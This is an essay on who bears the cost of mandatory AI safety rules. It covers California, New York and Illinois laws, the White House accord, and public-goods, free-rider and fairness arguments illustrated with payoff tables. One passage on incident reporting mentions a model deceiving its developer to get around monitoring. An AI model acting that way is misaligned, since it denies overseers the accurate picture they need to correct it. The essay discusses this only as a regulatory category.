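# Who Pays for Mandatory AI Safety: Costs to People Who Neither Benefit nor Consent

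## Kinds of safety requirement, kinds of cost, and who can lose

A mandatory AI safety requirement is a legal duty to test an AI system, report on it, have it audited, limit it or withhold it. Such duties are new in the United States. California and New York enacted theirs in late 2025, and Illinois followed in July 2026. All three aim mainly to prevent rare disasters, such as an AI system helping someone build a biological weapon. Complying takes money and sometimes time, and some of the people who bear that burden never asked for the protection.

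Suppose a translation agency in Lisbon rents a model from a large American developer. From 2028, Illinois law will require that developer to pay for an independent audit every year, and it might raise its prices slightly to cover the bill. The agency's owner thinks the risk of catastrophe is exaggerated, would not have chosen to pay for the audit, and has no vote in Illinois. According to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, the state laws apply to any developer whose models are available to people in those states, which means practically every major developer in the world. If prices rise, the owner pays for something that, in her view, brings her no benefit. Does that wrong her? If so, is the fault in the law itself or only in who bears its costs?

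### What developers must do

California's SB 53 mostly requires developers to produce documents. The law, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Those developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework. It must explain how they judge whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe (more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident) and what they will do if it could. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results. This in effect requires some testing, but the developer chooses the tests. The European Union's AI Act directly requires adversarial testing of the most capable general-purpose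 models.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents. California gives them 15 days to tell the state, and 24 hours to alert the authorities if lives are in imminent danger. These incidents include harm from a catastrophe. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. Illinois has the same 24-hour rule, but its ordinary deadline is 72 hours.

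Illinois goes furthest on audits. New York requires a single independent audit, when a developer grows large enough for the law to cover it, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). Illinois requires one every year. The auditor must have expertise in frontier models and no financial conflict of interest, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version of the findings. The maximum penalty for breaking the Illinois law is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million after that, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

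Limits on deployment are mostly still proposals. Bills in Congress would require evaluations before release and a way to suspend or shut down dangerous systems, but none has passed, according to the lawyer Jonathan Tam's survey of the American rules. California has something close to a deployment limit, because it requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks. If a framework commits the developer to holding back any model that crosses some danger threshold, that commitment becomes a legal duty. The developer can rewrite the framework, but within 30 days of a material change it must publish the new version and a justification. The EU's AI Act bans certain uses of AI outright, including social scoring.

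### Rules that a company can turn down

A voluntary commitment can read much like a law. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent board committee receives all their reports and makes sure problems get fixed. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that in December the signatories agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors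 by the end of the year, and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027.

An outside auditor is more than California requires, but nobody can enforce the accord, which Trump called "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it establishes no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. Companies could also decline to sign. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting but did not sign. A separate federal scheme for reviewing frontier models, which supports an executive order of June 2, is also voluntary. It was still confidential in September, when ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the president to publish it.

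California's legislature considered leaving safety reporting voluntary but decided against it. It wrote in SB 53 that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all developers reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

Whether a safety requirement is voluntary or compulsory matters here because the complaint is partly about consent, but even a voluntary requirement can impose costs on people who did not agree to it. A company that signs the accord agrees to pay its auditor, and it may pass the fee on to customers who had no say. Those customers can still move to a company that did not sign. A law that covers every large developer takes away most of that choice.

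### Who can bear the cost

Developers pay first, since the legal duties fall on them. But the largest developers are not the clearest examples of unwilling payers. Anthropic supported the Illinois bill and had people at the signing, and OpenAI endorsed it, though the industry coalition TechNet objected to the audits. A company may back a rule that costs it money for many reasons, including that the rule also binds its rivals, but a company that lobbied for a law cannot plausibly claim that it did not consent.

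Safety laws can also affect firms that build products on someone else's model. The Illinois act places no duties on ordinary business users, but National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* predicts that it will change their contracts with AI vendors, their checks before buying and their plans for handling incidents. These changes would create work for lawyers and compliance staff at companies that have never trained a model. Those companies' customers may then pay higher prices or get a product with fewer features.

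Safety requirements can harm people by delaying products that would help them. If a safety review holds up a diagnostic tool for six months, the patients the tool would have helped in that time lose out. That loss doesn't appear in any company's accounts, and most of the patients will never know about it, so they are probably the easiest losers to overlook.

People who live outside the places that make the rules can also lose. California, New York and Illinois have about 20 percent of the American population but, by their lawmakers' estimate, about 40 percent of the country's AI market, which is enough to set a national standard in practice. Roughly four in five Americans therefore live with rules that their state legislators did not pass. They can vote for Congress, which could replace the state laws with a federal one, but the agency owner in Lisbon can't.

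### Free riders and forced riders

Economists call something a public good when one person's use of it leaves no less for anyone else and nobody can exclude others from it. National defence is the stock example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*. A lower risk of an AI-assisted epidemic also fits the definition. Protecting a person in Lisbon makes a person in Ohio no less safe, and no one could sell the protection to one and deny it to the other. For the same reason, nobody can opt out of it.

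Public goods are closely tied to externalities, the effects of an activity on people who are not party to it. A developer that releases a dangerous model imposes a risk on people who never bought or used it. If the developer makes the model safer, those people benefit without paying.

In economics, a "good" is anything that satisfies somebody's desire, so a public good need not be good for everyone it reaches. A neighbourhood park, for example, is a public good even though it is a nuisance to residents with pollen allergies. Jonathan Anomaly (2015) argues in *Public goods and government action* that most real public goods either do not benefit everyone or benefit people unequally.

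The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* explains why it is hard to get people to pay for a public good voluntarily. If enough others pay, each person gets the good without contributing, and if too few do, one more contribution will not save it. Either way, each person is better off keeping their money, and when many people reason like this the good may never appear, even though they would all have been better off if everyone had paid. Someone who enjoys a shared good without bearing a share of its cost is a free rider. David Hume saw in the eighteenth century that the problem is worse in larger groups. Two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, but a thousand cannot, because each tries to leave the work to the rest.

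Compulsion solves this but creates a different problem. Some people who decline to pay want the good and hope that others will buy it. Others, called honest holdouts, decline because they do not want it. The two look alike from outside, and a tax or legal duty applies to both. *Public Goods and the Justification for the State*, a review of a book by the philosopher David Schmidtz, states the objection that government provision may get rid of free riding but makes honest holdouts pay for what they do not want. A forced rider is someone whom the law compels to bear more of a shared good's cost than the good is worth to them. The economist Alex Tabarrok teaches the free-rider and forced-rider problems together in a lecture that Joe Carter shares in *Public goods and the problems of free-riders and forced-riders*.

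People can contribute to a public good by giving up their own resources, as a volunteer soldier or a taxpayer does, or by holding back from something they would otherwise do, as a factory does when it limits its pollution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these resource contribution cases and constraint cases. Audit fees and staff time spent on incident reports are resource contributions. When the law forbids a developer to release a model, or a hospital to use one, for the safety of others, they contribute by not acting, which we can call "forced abstention". The losses from forced abstention are easy to miss and hard to measure because no one is billed for them. Forced abstention also raises a moral question that an audit fee does not, since the person who must hold back may be the one who would have created the danger.

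### Five parties and a bill of 100

Suppose a safety rule costs 100 in total, 20 for each of five parties. The parties differ in how much the protection is worth to them, meaning the most each would pay for it.

| Party | Value of the protection | Equal share of the cost | Net result | Charge in proportion to value | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 20 | +40 | 41.4 | +18.6 |
| B | 50 | 20 | +30 | 34.5 | +15.5 |
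| C | 30 | 20 | +10 | 20.7 | +9.3 |
| D | 5 | 20 | −15 | 3.4 | +1.6 |
| E | 0 | 20 | −20 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 145 | 100 | +45 | 100 | +45 |

No party would buy the protection alone, because it is worth less than 100 to each of them. A and B might buy it together, since it is worth 110 to the two of them, and C would then benefit without paying. Five parties could reach such an agreement, but if each letter stands for a million people, they almost certainly would not, which is the case for a compulsory rule.

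With equal shares, D and E are forced riders, so the rule is not a Pareto improvement, which is a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Hardly any real policy is one, so many economists use the Kaldor-Hicks test instead. A change passes that test if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. A, B and C gain 80 in total while D and E lose 35, so the winners could fully compensate the losers and keep 45. The rule passes whether or not they pay anything. If they do pay, the rule and the payment together make a Pareto improvement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that if they do not pay, the fact that they could have is little consolation to D and E.

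The same numbers apply to forced abstention. If the rule forbids the use of some model, and each party would have gained 20 by using it, E still loses 20.

E's zero may mean that E faces none of the danger, or that E faces it and does not believe in it. D's 5 may reflect a small risk or a lack of money, since what people will pay depends on what they have. Anomaly argues that governments should look at the preferences people would hold if they were reasonably well informed, citing parents who refused the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine because they wrongly believed that it caused autism. On that view, a zero based on a mistake about AI risk would not settle whether E loses. Anomaly also warns that officials could justify repressive laws by claiming that people would want them if they knew better. That danger seems a good deal larger with AI catastrophe, where the risk is disputed, than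 with vaccines, where the evidence was clear.

If each party instead pays in proportion to the value it places on the protection, nobody loses. As the right-hand side of the table shows, A pays 41.4, D pays 3.4 and E pays nothing. Economists call charges of this kind Lindahl prices. (Strictly, a Lindahl price depends on what one more unit of the good is worth to each person, but a legislature can only pass or reject a rule, so a share of the total value is the natural substitute.) A's and B's net gains fall to about half what they were under equal shares and C's falls from 10 to 9.3, but all three still gain. The total cost and total benefit stay the same.

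The weakness is that someone has to find out the values, and every party with a positive value has a reason to understate it. Suppose A reports 30 instead of 60. The reported total falls to 115, which still justifies the rule, and A's charge drops from 41.4 to 26.1 while B, C and D make up the difference. If B then also reports 30, the total falls to 95. The rule now appears to cost more than it is worth, and all five go without a protection whose true value is 145.

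It is uncertain how often people would misstate their preferences. The economist Leif Johansen argued in 1977 that there is little evidence of people doing so systematically in elections, and economists have designed payment schemes that make honest answers worthwhile, though at considerable expense. Survey answers bind nobody, so people have less reason to lie, but their answers can be inconsistent. In one survey that Anomaly describes, some people offered more to preserve each of three wilderness areas than to preserve all three together. It is surely harder to put a price on a slightly smaller chance of an AI catastrophe than on a wilderness.

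## Why everyone can be made to pay for a protection that everyone gets

Compensation makes up for a loss. The best case for making people pay for AI safety without compensating them is that most of them lose nothing overall, once the protection they get is counted. A developer that must pay to test its models may still be better off than if neither it nor its rivals had to test.

### Two developers and a shared danger

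Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, sell similar models and would each earn 50 if both tested them fully. If only one cuts testing, it reaches customers sooner and takes 20 of its rival's business. But each developer that cuts testing also raises the chance of a disaster, which costs each company 15 on average through lawsuits, a collapse of public trust or worse. In the table, Alder's earnings come first.

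| | Birch tests | Birch cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Alder tests | 50, 50 | 15, 55 |
| Alder cuts | 55, 15 | 20, 20 |

Alder earns more by cutting than by testing, whatever Birch does. It earns 55 instead of 50 if Birch tests, and 20 instead of 15 if Birch cuts. Birch faces the same choice, so both cut and earn 20 each, when they could have earned 50 each by testing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen even if both companies care about the danger. By cutting, Alder gains 20 and bears 15 of the added risk, while Birch bears another 15 of the risk and loses the business.

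A fine of 10 for cutting is enough to change this. Alder would then earn 45 by cutting against a rival that tests, and 10 by cutting against a rival that cuts, so testing is better in both cases. Both companies would therefore test and avoid the fine, and each would gain 30 from the law even though it restricts them. If audits and reports cost each company 20, and the fine rose enough to stop them skipping those as well, each would still earn 30, compared with 20 without the law.

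Larger groups can face the same problem. In an irrigation example from CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, a farmer called Kim is better off by 2 if she does not contribute, however many of the others do. Yet each of the four farmers gets 22 if everyone contributes and nothing if nobody does.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield applied this reasoning to AI in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), when all three worked at OpenAI. They described a race to the bottom on safety, in which one company cuts its testing to move faster and its rivals do the same to keep up. Their remedies were mostly cooperative, such as joint research and more openness to oversight. In 2023, after an open letter asked laboratories to stop training models stronger than GPT-4 for six months, the philosopher Tim Juvshik argued in *AI exemplifies the 'free rider' problem*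 that goodwill would not be enough and the rules had to carry penalties, because companies that kept going would get ahead and also share the benefits of other companies' caution. Juvshik compared the situation to a subway that everyone wants and nobody wants to pay for. The case for compulsion is stronger for AI safety, because a subway can keep out people who don't pay, but nobody can be excluded from a lower risk of catastrophe.

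*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a larger version of the game, in which three laboratories compete for a commercial prize. Arriving earlier improves a laboratory's odds of winning, but a catastrophe at any of them destroys what all three have at stake, and each bears only part of the danger that its own speed adds. When they race, they get through the most dangerous stretch of AI development in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on research, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 6 percent. Gan took the 75 percent figure, which is an input to the model, from a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. If the input is 25 percent instead, the common limit lowers the chance to about 4 percent.

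In the model, Gan chose the limit that maximises the laboratories' combined payoff, without adding anything for the public. On these assumptions, self-interest alone would lead the companies to want a law that slowed them down, provided it slowed their rivals too.

There is a little evidence that people behave this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a simplified race responded to their opponent's earlier choices, and those who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. The participants were not companies, but the result fits the idea that a developer's caution depends on its rivals' caution.

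### When a rule does not help the companies it binds

The argument depends on how much business a company wins by cutting its testing. If customers care about safety and can recognise it, cutting wins less. Suppose it wins 10 of the rival's business instead of 20. If Birch tests, Alder earns 45 by cutting and 50 by testing. If Birch cuts, Alder earns 20 by cutting and 25 by testing. Each company earns more by testing whatever the other does, so both test without a law requiring it.

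Askell and colleagues accept that markets reward safety in many industries, and that entering a market second is sometimes an advantage. They are less hopeful about AI, because buyers can hardly judge how safe a complex model is and much of the harm falls on people who bought nothing. They cite Volkswagen's 2018 recall of more than 8,000 vehicles that might have had a brake fault, which gave pedestrians as well as customers a reason to care about the brakes. Incentives can also differ along the supply chain. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) finds that competition generally pushes firms that build on a model to spend more on safety, while the model's provider may spend too little.

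A high enough risk can also turn the game into a stag hunt, in which each side will cooperate if it trusts the other to. Suppose one careless developer already costs each company 25, and a second adds only 10. If Birch tests, Alder earns 50 by testing and 45 by cutting, so it would rather test. If Birch cuts, Alder earns only 5 by testing and 15 by cutting, so it would rather cut. The LessWrong essay *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* argues that the race to build superintelligence becomes a stag hunt once the chance of doom passes a threshold. That threshold is 10 percent if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 50 percent if the two are equal. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, likewise call the race between states a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms and find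 that low danger leads to racing and high danger rules it out, while at levels in between the firms may settle into either racing or restraint.

Developers in a stag hunt need assurance more than the threat of punishment. That weakens the case for heavy penalties, but does little to weaken the case for compulsory reports and audits, which are one way for companies to find out whether their rivals are being careful. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their capabilities for a while. The firms in this model care about disaster only because it would end their profits, so a pace that suits both firms may be too fast for everyone else, and outsiders still need protection.

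A rule can also require safety work without limiting how fast laboratories develop AI. In Gan's model, requiring every laboratory to give 25 percent of its computing power to safety instead of 5 percent would lead them to race faster, and the risk would fall only from 75 to 54 percent. California, New York and Illinois regulate testing, reporting and audits, so their laws would probably bring only some of the gain that a common speed limit could.

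The exception raised most often in politics is a developer the law doesn't cover. Suppose the law binds Alder, but Birch operates abroad and cuts its testing. Alder ends up with 15 instead of the 20 it would have had without the law. The law still halves the added risk, but Alder pays for that and Birch takes its customers. In Gan's model, a single laboratory that slows down achieves 27 percent of the risk reduction that a common limit would. Juvshik warned in 2023 that China and Japan could free-ride on American regulation. The American state laws avoid part of this problem by covering foreign developers that offer their models to residents, but they can't reach a developer that stays out of those markets.

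Some governments conclude that they should not regulate either. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" and disputes three assumptions behind it. The first is that a technological lead lasts. Abiri replies that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 percent to 2 percent in thirteen months. The second is that regulation badly slows innovation, whereas Abiri argues that clear rules often help companies by reducing uncertainty. The third is that the faster country is safer. Abiri thinks deregulation makes it easier for adversaries to obtain dangerous tools and harder for anyone to control advanced systems, so each country that deregulates to move faster leaves all countries more vulnerable.

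If a lead disappears in about a year, a country gains little by sprinting, but it could lose its lead just as quickly by slowing down. But a joint rule is necessary only if sprinting brings some real advantage. If safety rules cost a country little and protect it whatever others do, countries are not in a prisoner's dilemma, and each should regulate without waiting for the rest.

### Hart, Rawls and the tiger fence

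The agency owner in Lisbon has a reason to help pay for a safety rule because it protects her too, and other people are bearing costs to make that protection possible. The rule's benefit to developers gives her no reason to pay, since she is not competing in their race.

In 1955 the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart proposed a principle he called mutuality of restrictions. When people limit their own freedom under shared rules, they have a right to similar restraint from those who have benefited. Philosophers now call this idea, in its various versions, the principle of fairness. It suits AI safety because it covers restraint as well as money. A developer that withholds a dangerous model under a shared rule has a complaint against a rival that benefits from the lower risk but releases a dangerous model of its own.

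John Rawls at first followed Hart, but in 1971 he narrowed the principle. In his version, a person owes an institution something only if the institution is just and the person has voluntarily accepted its benefits or used the opportunities it offers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the change to the fact that the state gives people benefits they cannot avoid and claims the right to make them pay. Robert Nozick later raised the same worry with the example of neighbours who set up a public address system and demand that everyone take a turn running it. Rawls's version covers a passenger who boards a tram without paying, but it doesn't seem to cover the agency owner, who never accepted the protection and could not have declined it.

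Richard Arneson, Garrett Cullity and George Klosko have defended the principle without Rawls's limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates their case with a village threatened by tigers.

The villagers propose that everyone gather wood for a fence to keep out tigers, and one man refuses. He did not ask for a fence and would rather risk an attack. But carrying wood for an afternoon would harm him far less than a tiger might, and the others are asking no more of him than of themselves. The fence will surround the village, so it will protect him whether he helps or not, and the others cannot give him the choice to go without it.

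A villager who refuses to help build a fence against tigers does no harm, since the fence is just as good without his few branches. The others complain that he has given himself a privilege, safety without work, that he can enjoy only because they don't all claim it. To defend himself to them in good faith, he could propose either that nobody build the fence or that the others build it without him. The first would expose the whole village to tigers to save each person an afternoon, and for the second he has no good reason why he should be the one to stay home. Neither proposal is reasonable, so his refusal is unfair even though he never asked for the fence.

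*Moral Free Riding* (Cullity, 1995) argues that the fare-dodger on the tram is unfair because he depends on others' willingness to pay and makes an exception of himself. The same is true of a fisherman who goes on polluting a lake after everyone else has agreed to stop. Someone who agrees with Rawls might reply that the fare-dodger is different from the fisherman because he chose to ride. But paying passengers also choose to ride, so the choice is not unfair in itself. The unfairness doesn't depend on planning to ride free either, because a passenger who boards intending to pay, sees no conductor and decides to keep quiet is just as unfair. This is a strong argument against people who think fare-dodging is unfair, but it will not persuade anyone who sees nothing wrong with it.

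Cullity thinks that some unrequested benefits create no debt. If elves mend shoes left outside overnight and then send a bill, the owner may refuse to pay, even if the work was excellent and the price fair. If everyone could charge for favours nobody asked for, practically everybody would be worse off.

On the view that the fence illustrates, refusing to pay is unfair if the benefit is worth more to each person than it costs them, the costs are fairly shared, and nobody can supply the good only to those willing to pay. Arneson adds that it must be infeasible to attract voluntary contributions with private rewards, such as a discount for members. Cullity asks whether practically everyone would be worse off if all similar demands were binding, rather than requiring that the good reach everyone. His test rules out the elves' demand for payment.

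### Whether AI safety rules meet the conditions

Protection from catastrophe is a public good, so nobody can supply it only to people willing to pay for it. Protection for a product's own users can be sold separately. If a law requires a developer to test whether its chatbot gives users bad medical advice, the developer could otherwise have sold both a tested version and a cheaper untested one. Someone who chose the untested version would not be relying on anyone else's payment or restraint. Fairness to other buyers is therefore not a reason to require the test, though there may be other good reasons, such as that buyers cannot judge the risk.

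Many rules protect both users and outsiders. A test that stops a model from producing intimate images of real people without their consent may spare its users legal trouble, but it mainly protects the people who would appear in the images. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses these victims as an example of third parties harmed by AI. The fairness argument applies only to the part of such a rule's cost that pays for protecting outsiders. It applies to most of California's law, which is mainly about catastrophes.

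It is much harder to tell whether the protection is worth its cost to each person. When the five parties share the bill of 100 equally, D and E are forced riders, so on this test neither acts unfairly by refusing. If charges were proportional to value, the principle would apply to D, but E would still owe nothing. Cullity makes some allowance for people who are wrong about what they gain, since his free riders refuse to pay for goods that they realise, or ought to realise, are worth the price. That could include an E who faces the danger but does not believe in it. The evidence would have to be good enough that E ought to believe in it, which is much easier to argue for tigers at the edge of the village than for AI catastrophe.

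The added cost is probably small for most customers. Suppose the agency owner would pay $10 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of dying, and the Illinois audit adds $10 a year to her bill. Counting only her own survival, the audit is worth the money if it lowers her yearly chance of dying in an AI catastrophe by at least one in a million. If her yearly chance is one in a thousand, the audit has to remove only a thousandth of it. If it is one in ten million, no audit could be worth $10 to her. People who are forced to go without AI can lose far more. A patient who goes without a useful diagnostic tool for six months may lose more than the protection is worth, even if the risk of catastrophe is real.

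The American laws put the duties on the largest developers, whose models create much of the danger. The fence is a misleading guide to fair shares here, because the tigers come from the forest, while some of the people protected from AI risk also create it. If one household in the village were breeding the tigers, few people would think that its neighbours owed an equal share of the wood. This supports charging developers, and it makes the charge look less fair when they pass it on. But if prices did not rise at all, the agency owner would be a free rider, because she would get a little extra safety from Illinois and pay nothing for it.

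Cullity's test about similar demands raises a problem that the village does not have. If Illinois may in effect charge people in Lisbon for protecting them, so may every other legislature. One audit might be worth its cost, but a hundred overlapping ones, each with its own rules and paperwork, could leave almost everyone worse off. The argument is therefore stronger for a common international standard, or for countries that accept one another's audits, than for many separate laws.

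### From an unfair refusal to the use of force

Someone can act unfairly without giving anyone else the right to use force. The villagers could build their fence and do no more than think badly of the man who would not help. To justify compelling him, defenders of the principle also claim that the good is important enough and that it is unreasonable to expect people to produce it without penalties. Klosko and others think that important goods supplied by the state meet both conditions, and they use the principle to argue for a duty to obey the state.

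Cullity treats the use of force as a separate question from fairness. The fishermen may call the polluter unfair, but they may not take it on themselves to make him pay, because practically everyone would be worse off if people enforced their own complaints instead of leaving it to the police. A compulsory scheme must also benefit the person it compels by more than it burdens them, and this is harder to achieve because the burden now includes a loss of freedom. Party C gains 10 when all five share the cost equally, but if being forced is worse for C than losing 10, C no longer gains.

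The case for compulsion is strongest for large developers, because the prisoner's dilemma gives a reason to expect voluntary restraint to fail. Several leading companies have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds limited evidence about how well these work in the long run. Gan's model predicts that the White House accord will not slow the race, because each signatory still gains as much as before from speeding up. This reason for compulsion is weaker if the danger is high enough to make the race a stag hunt, in which each developer prefers to hold back as long as the others do. A reliable system of mutual inspection might then be enough.

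Some critics reject the reasoning altogether. The reasoning depends on what the man who refuses to pay could say to the others if they were all working out shared terms in good faith. But someone who never wanted to join the group can answer that the group is using its standards for members to justify making him a member. The philosopher A. John Simmons objects that the state is not the kind of cooperative scheme the principle covers, that people have no duty to contribute when they dispute which goods the group should produce, and that some citizens may not gain on balance.

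A developer's claim that it only wants to be left alone is weak, because it sells to the public and creates a risk for other people. E can make the claim more convincingly. Anomaly observes that when some people regard a public good as harmful, providing it begins to look more like redistribution than mutual benefit. The same seems true when E pays 20 and gets nothing in return.

Defenders of compulsion then need a different argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that if a benefit is widespread enough and only force can secure it, E might be unreasonable to object merely because E does not gain. Where people strongly disagree about which goods are worth having, fairness requires them to decide democratically, with some limits on what a majority may take from a minority. If E lives in Chicago, E can vote against legislators who support the audits, but the agency owner in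 Lisbon cannot, so an appeal to democracy does not justify making her pay.

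## Why people who would rather do without the protection object to paying

When the five parties split the safety bill equally, E pays 20 for protection that is worth nothing to E. E is an honest holdout, who would be just as content if nobody bought the protection, though supporters of the rule may suspect E of free riding. E asks only that A, B and C pay for what they want, as they would for a holiday. If they reply that the protection covers E too, E can answer that it would have cost them the same if E did not exist.

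### Nozick's neighbours

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) imagines a neighbourhood of 365 adults who find a public address system and decide to entertain one another. Each takes one day a year to play records, read the news and tell funny stories. One resident has sometimes opened her window to listen and laughed at some of the jokes. After 138 days her turn comes. Nozick thinks she owes the neighbours nothing, because a year of entertainment may be worth less to her than the day she would have to give up.

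Nozick argues that a principle of fairness should at least require that people gain more than they pay. C's case meets this requirement, since C gains 10. But Nozick doubts that this is enough. The resident might enjoy the broadcasts and still prefer to spend her day on a different shared project, such as readings of philosophy. Similarly, someone who fears an AI-assisted epidemic may think vaccine factories are a better use of money than audits of AI developers.

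Nozick also imagines a person who throws books into people's houses and then demands payment. The householder owes nothing, even if he has no better use for the money. Nozick thinks the demand is even weaker if the thrower was doing it for exercise. This point applies well to AI safety, because Alder and Birch, the two developers in the prisoner's dilemma, each gain from a law that makes both of them test. They therefore have a poor claim to charge outsiders as if they had done them a favour.

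One reply is that a novel is a trifle, and that most people would think a poisoned householder owed the price of an antidote thrown through his window. This is why defenders of the principle of fairness prefer examples like tiger fences to examples like loudspeakers. But the householder has to know that he has been poisoned, and E does not think that he has. The economist Hans-Hermann Hoppe, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, objects that the usual argument for public goods would license force whenever somebody could show that a good helps other people and would otherwise go unfunded, conditions that almost any project could meet.

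Nozick later argued, in 2001, that a society may force people only to respect others' negative rights, meaning rights not to have certain things done to them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*. A law against recklessly endangering strangers could fit within that limit, but it is harder to see how a charge on bystanders for their own protection could.

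### Whether the willing could pay for it themselves

If A, B and C want the protection, they could try to buy it without E. *Public Goods and the Justification for the State* describes a contract that David Schmidtz proposed for this purpose. Each person pledges a share, and the pledges bind only if everyone signs. Signers therefore can't lose money on a project that fails for lack of funds, and nobody can refuse to sign and still enjoy what others pay for, because the project needs every signature. If everyone values the good at more than their share, everyone has a reason to sign.

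Schmidtz argues that force is necessary only when honest holdouts exist and nobody can tell who they are. If there are none, the contract works without force. If the organisers can identify the holdouts, they can leave them out and require unanimity among the rest. His conclusion is awkward for defenders of compulsion, because when force is necessary, the state has to justify "using some as means to the ends of others", which is far more controversial than helping people get what they all want.

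If the organisers can replace a refused contract with a new one, someone who would gain by signing may have a reason to refuse. Suppose they first ask all five parties for 20 each, and D and E refuse. They then offer a new contract to the other three, at 40 for A, 35 for B and 25 for C. All three would gain by signing. But C may notice that A and B would still gain if they paid 55 and 45, and may pretend to be an honest holdout in the hope of a third contract that leaves C out. The review makes this objection and suggests that organisers could commit themselves to a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. That might work with five parties, but among five million somebody will always refuse, and a single refusal would end the project.

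The economist Earl Brubaker (1975), in *Free Ride, Free Revelation, or Golden Rule?*, questioned whether people hide their preferences as much as the theory predicts. If people know they will get a good only once the group has pledged enough, anyone who understates what it is worth to them risks losing it. Later experiments partly support him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a typical one, in which ten students each receive €10 and decide how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally. As in the farmers' irrigation project, purely selfish people would give nothing. The students usually give between 40 and 60 percent of what would be best for the group, though they give less as the game goes on.

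Free riding is real but less common than textbooks suggest. That is little help in funding a safety rule that costs 100 and is useless if only 60 is raised, but it means officials shouldn't assume that everyone who declines to pay is a free rider.

de Jasay (1989), in *Social Contract, Free Ride*, goes further and argues that self-interest alone can lead some people to pay while others do not. Those who pay know that they are carrying the rest, but they would rather do that than risk losing the good. Taxation, he thinks, swaps these volunteers for conscripts and gets little in return. The White House accord has a similar division, since six companies signed and others at the same lunch did not.

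De Jasay nevertheless accepts that some choices are indivisible. Nobody can choose a speed limit or fluoridated water for themselves without choosing it for others, and he considers it arbitrary to give any one person the decision or a veto. Releasing a dangerous model looks much more like one of these choices than like a personal one, such as what to have for lunch. His case against compulsion is therefore weaker for a developer who wants to release such a model than for a customer who doesn't want to pay for the audit.

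### How many people should have to agree

The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell thought it unjust to make people pay for activities that don't benefit them. In 1896 he proposed that a parliament should vote on each item of spending together with the taxes to fund it, and pass it only with nearly everyone's support, such as five-sixths of the votes. He reasoned that if a project is worth more than it costs, the taxes can be divided so that everybody gains. If nobody can find a division that nearly all accept, the project probably isn't worth having.

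With equal shares, the safety rule gets three votes out of five and fails, so its supporters have to offer something better. If they charge each person in proportion to the rule's value to that person, A, B, C and D all gain and E loses nothing, so the rule can pass.

Wicksell did not require full unanimity because a single voter could then demand payment from everyone else. D, which gains only 1.6 under the proportional charge, could demand 10 for its vote, and the others would still be better off paying. But any rule short of unanimity allows someone to be charged without their consent. If four votes out of five are enough, the other parties could charge E 20 and split the remaining 80 as 34, 28, 15 and 3, and all four would vote in favour.

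In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock described a trade-off in how many people must agree to a group decision. Requiring more people to agree reduces what anyone can expect to lose by being outvoted, but each decision then takes more time and bargaining. They asked which voting rule people would choose before knowing which side of future votes they would be on. The best rule has the lowest total of expected losses and time and effort spent deciding.

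| Votes needed | Expected loss from being outvoted | Cost of reaching agreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 2 | 35 | 3 | 38 |
| 3 | 22 | 8 | 30 |
| 4 | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| 5 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

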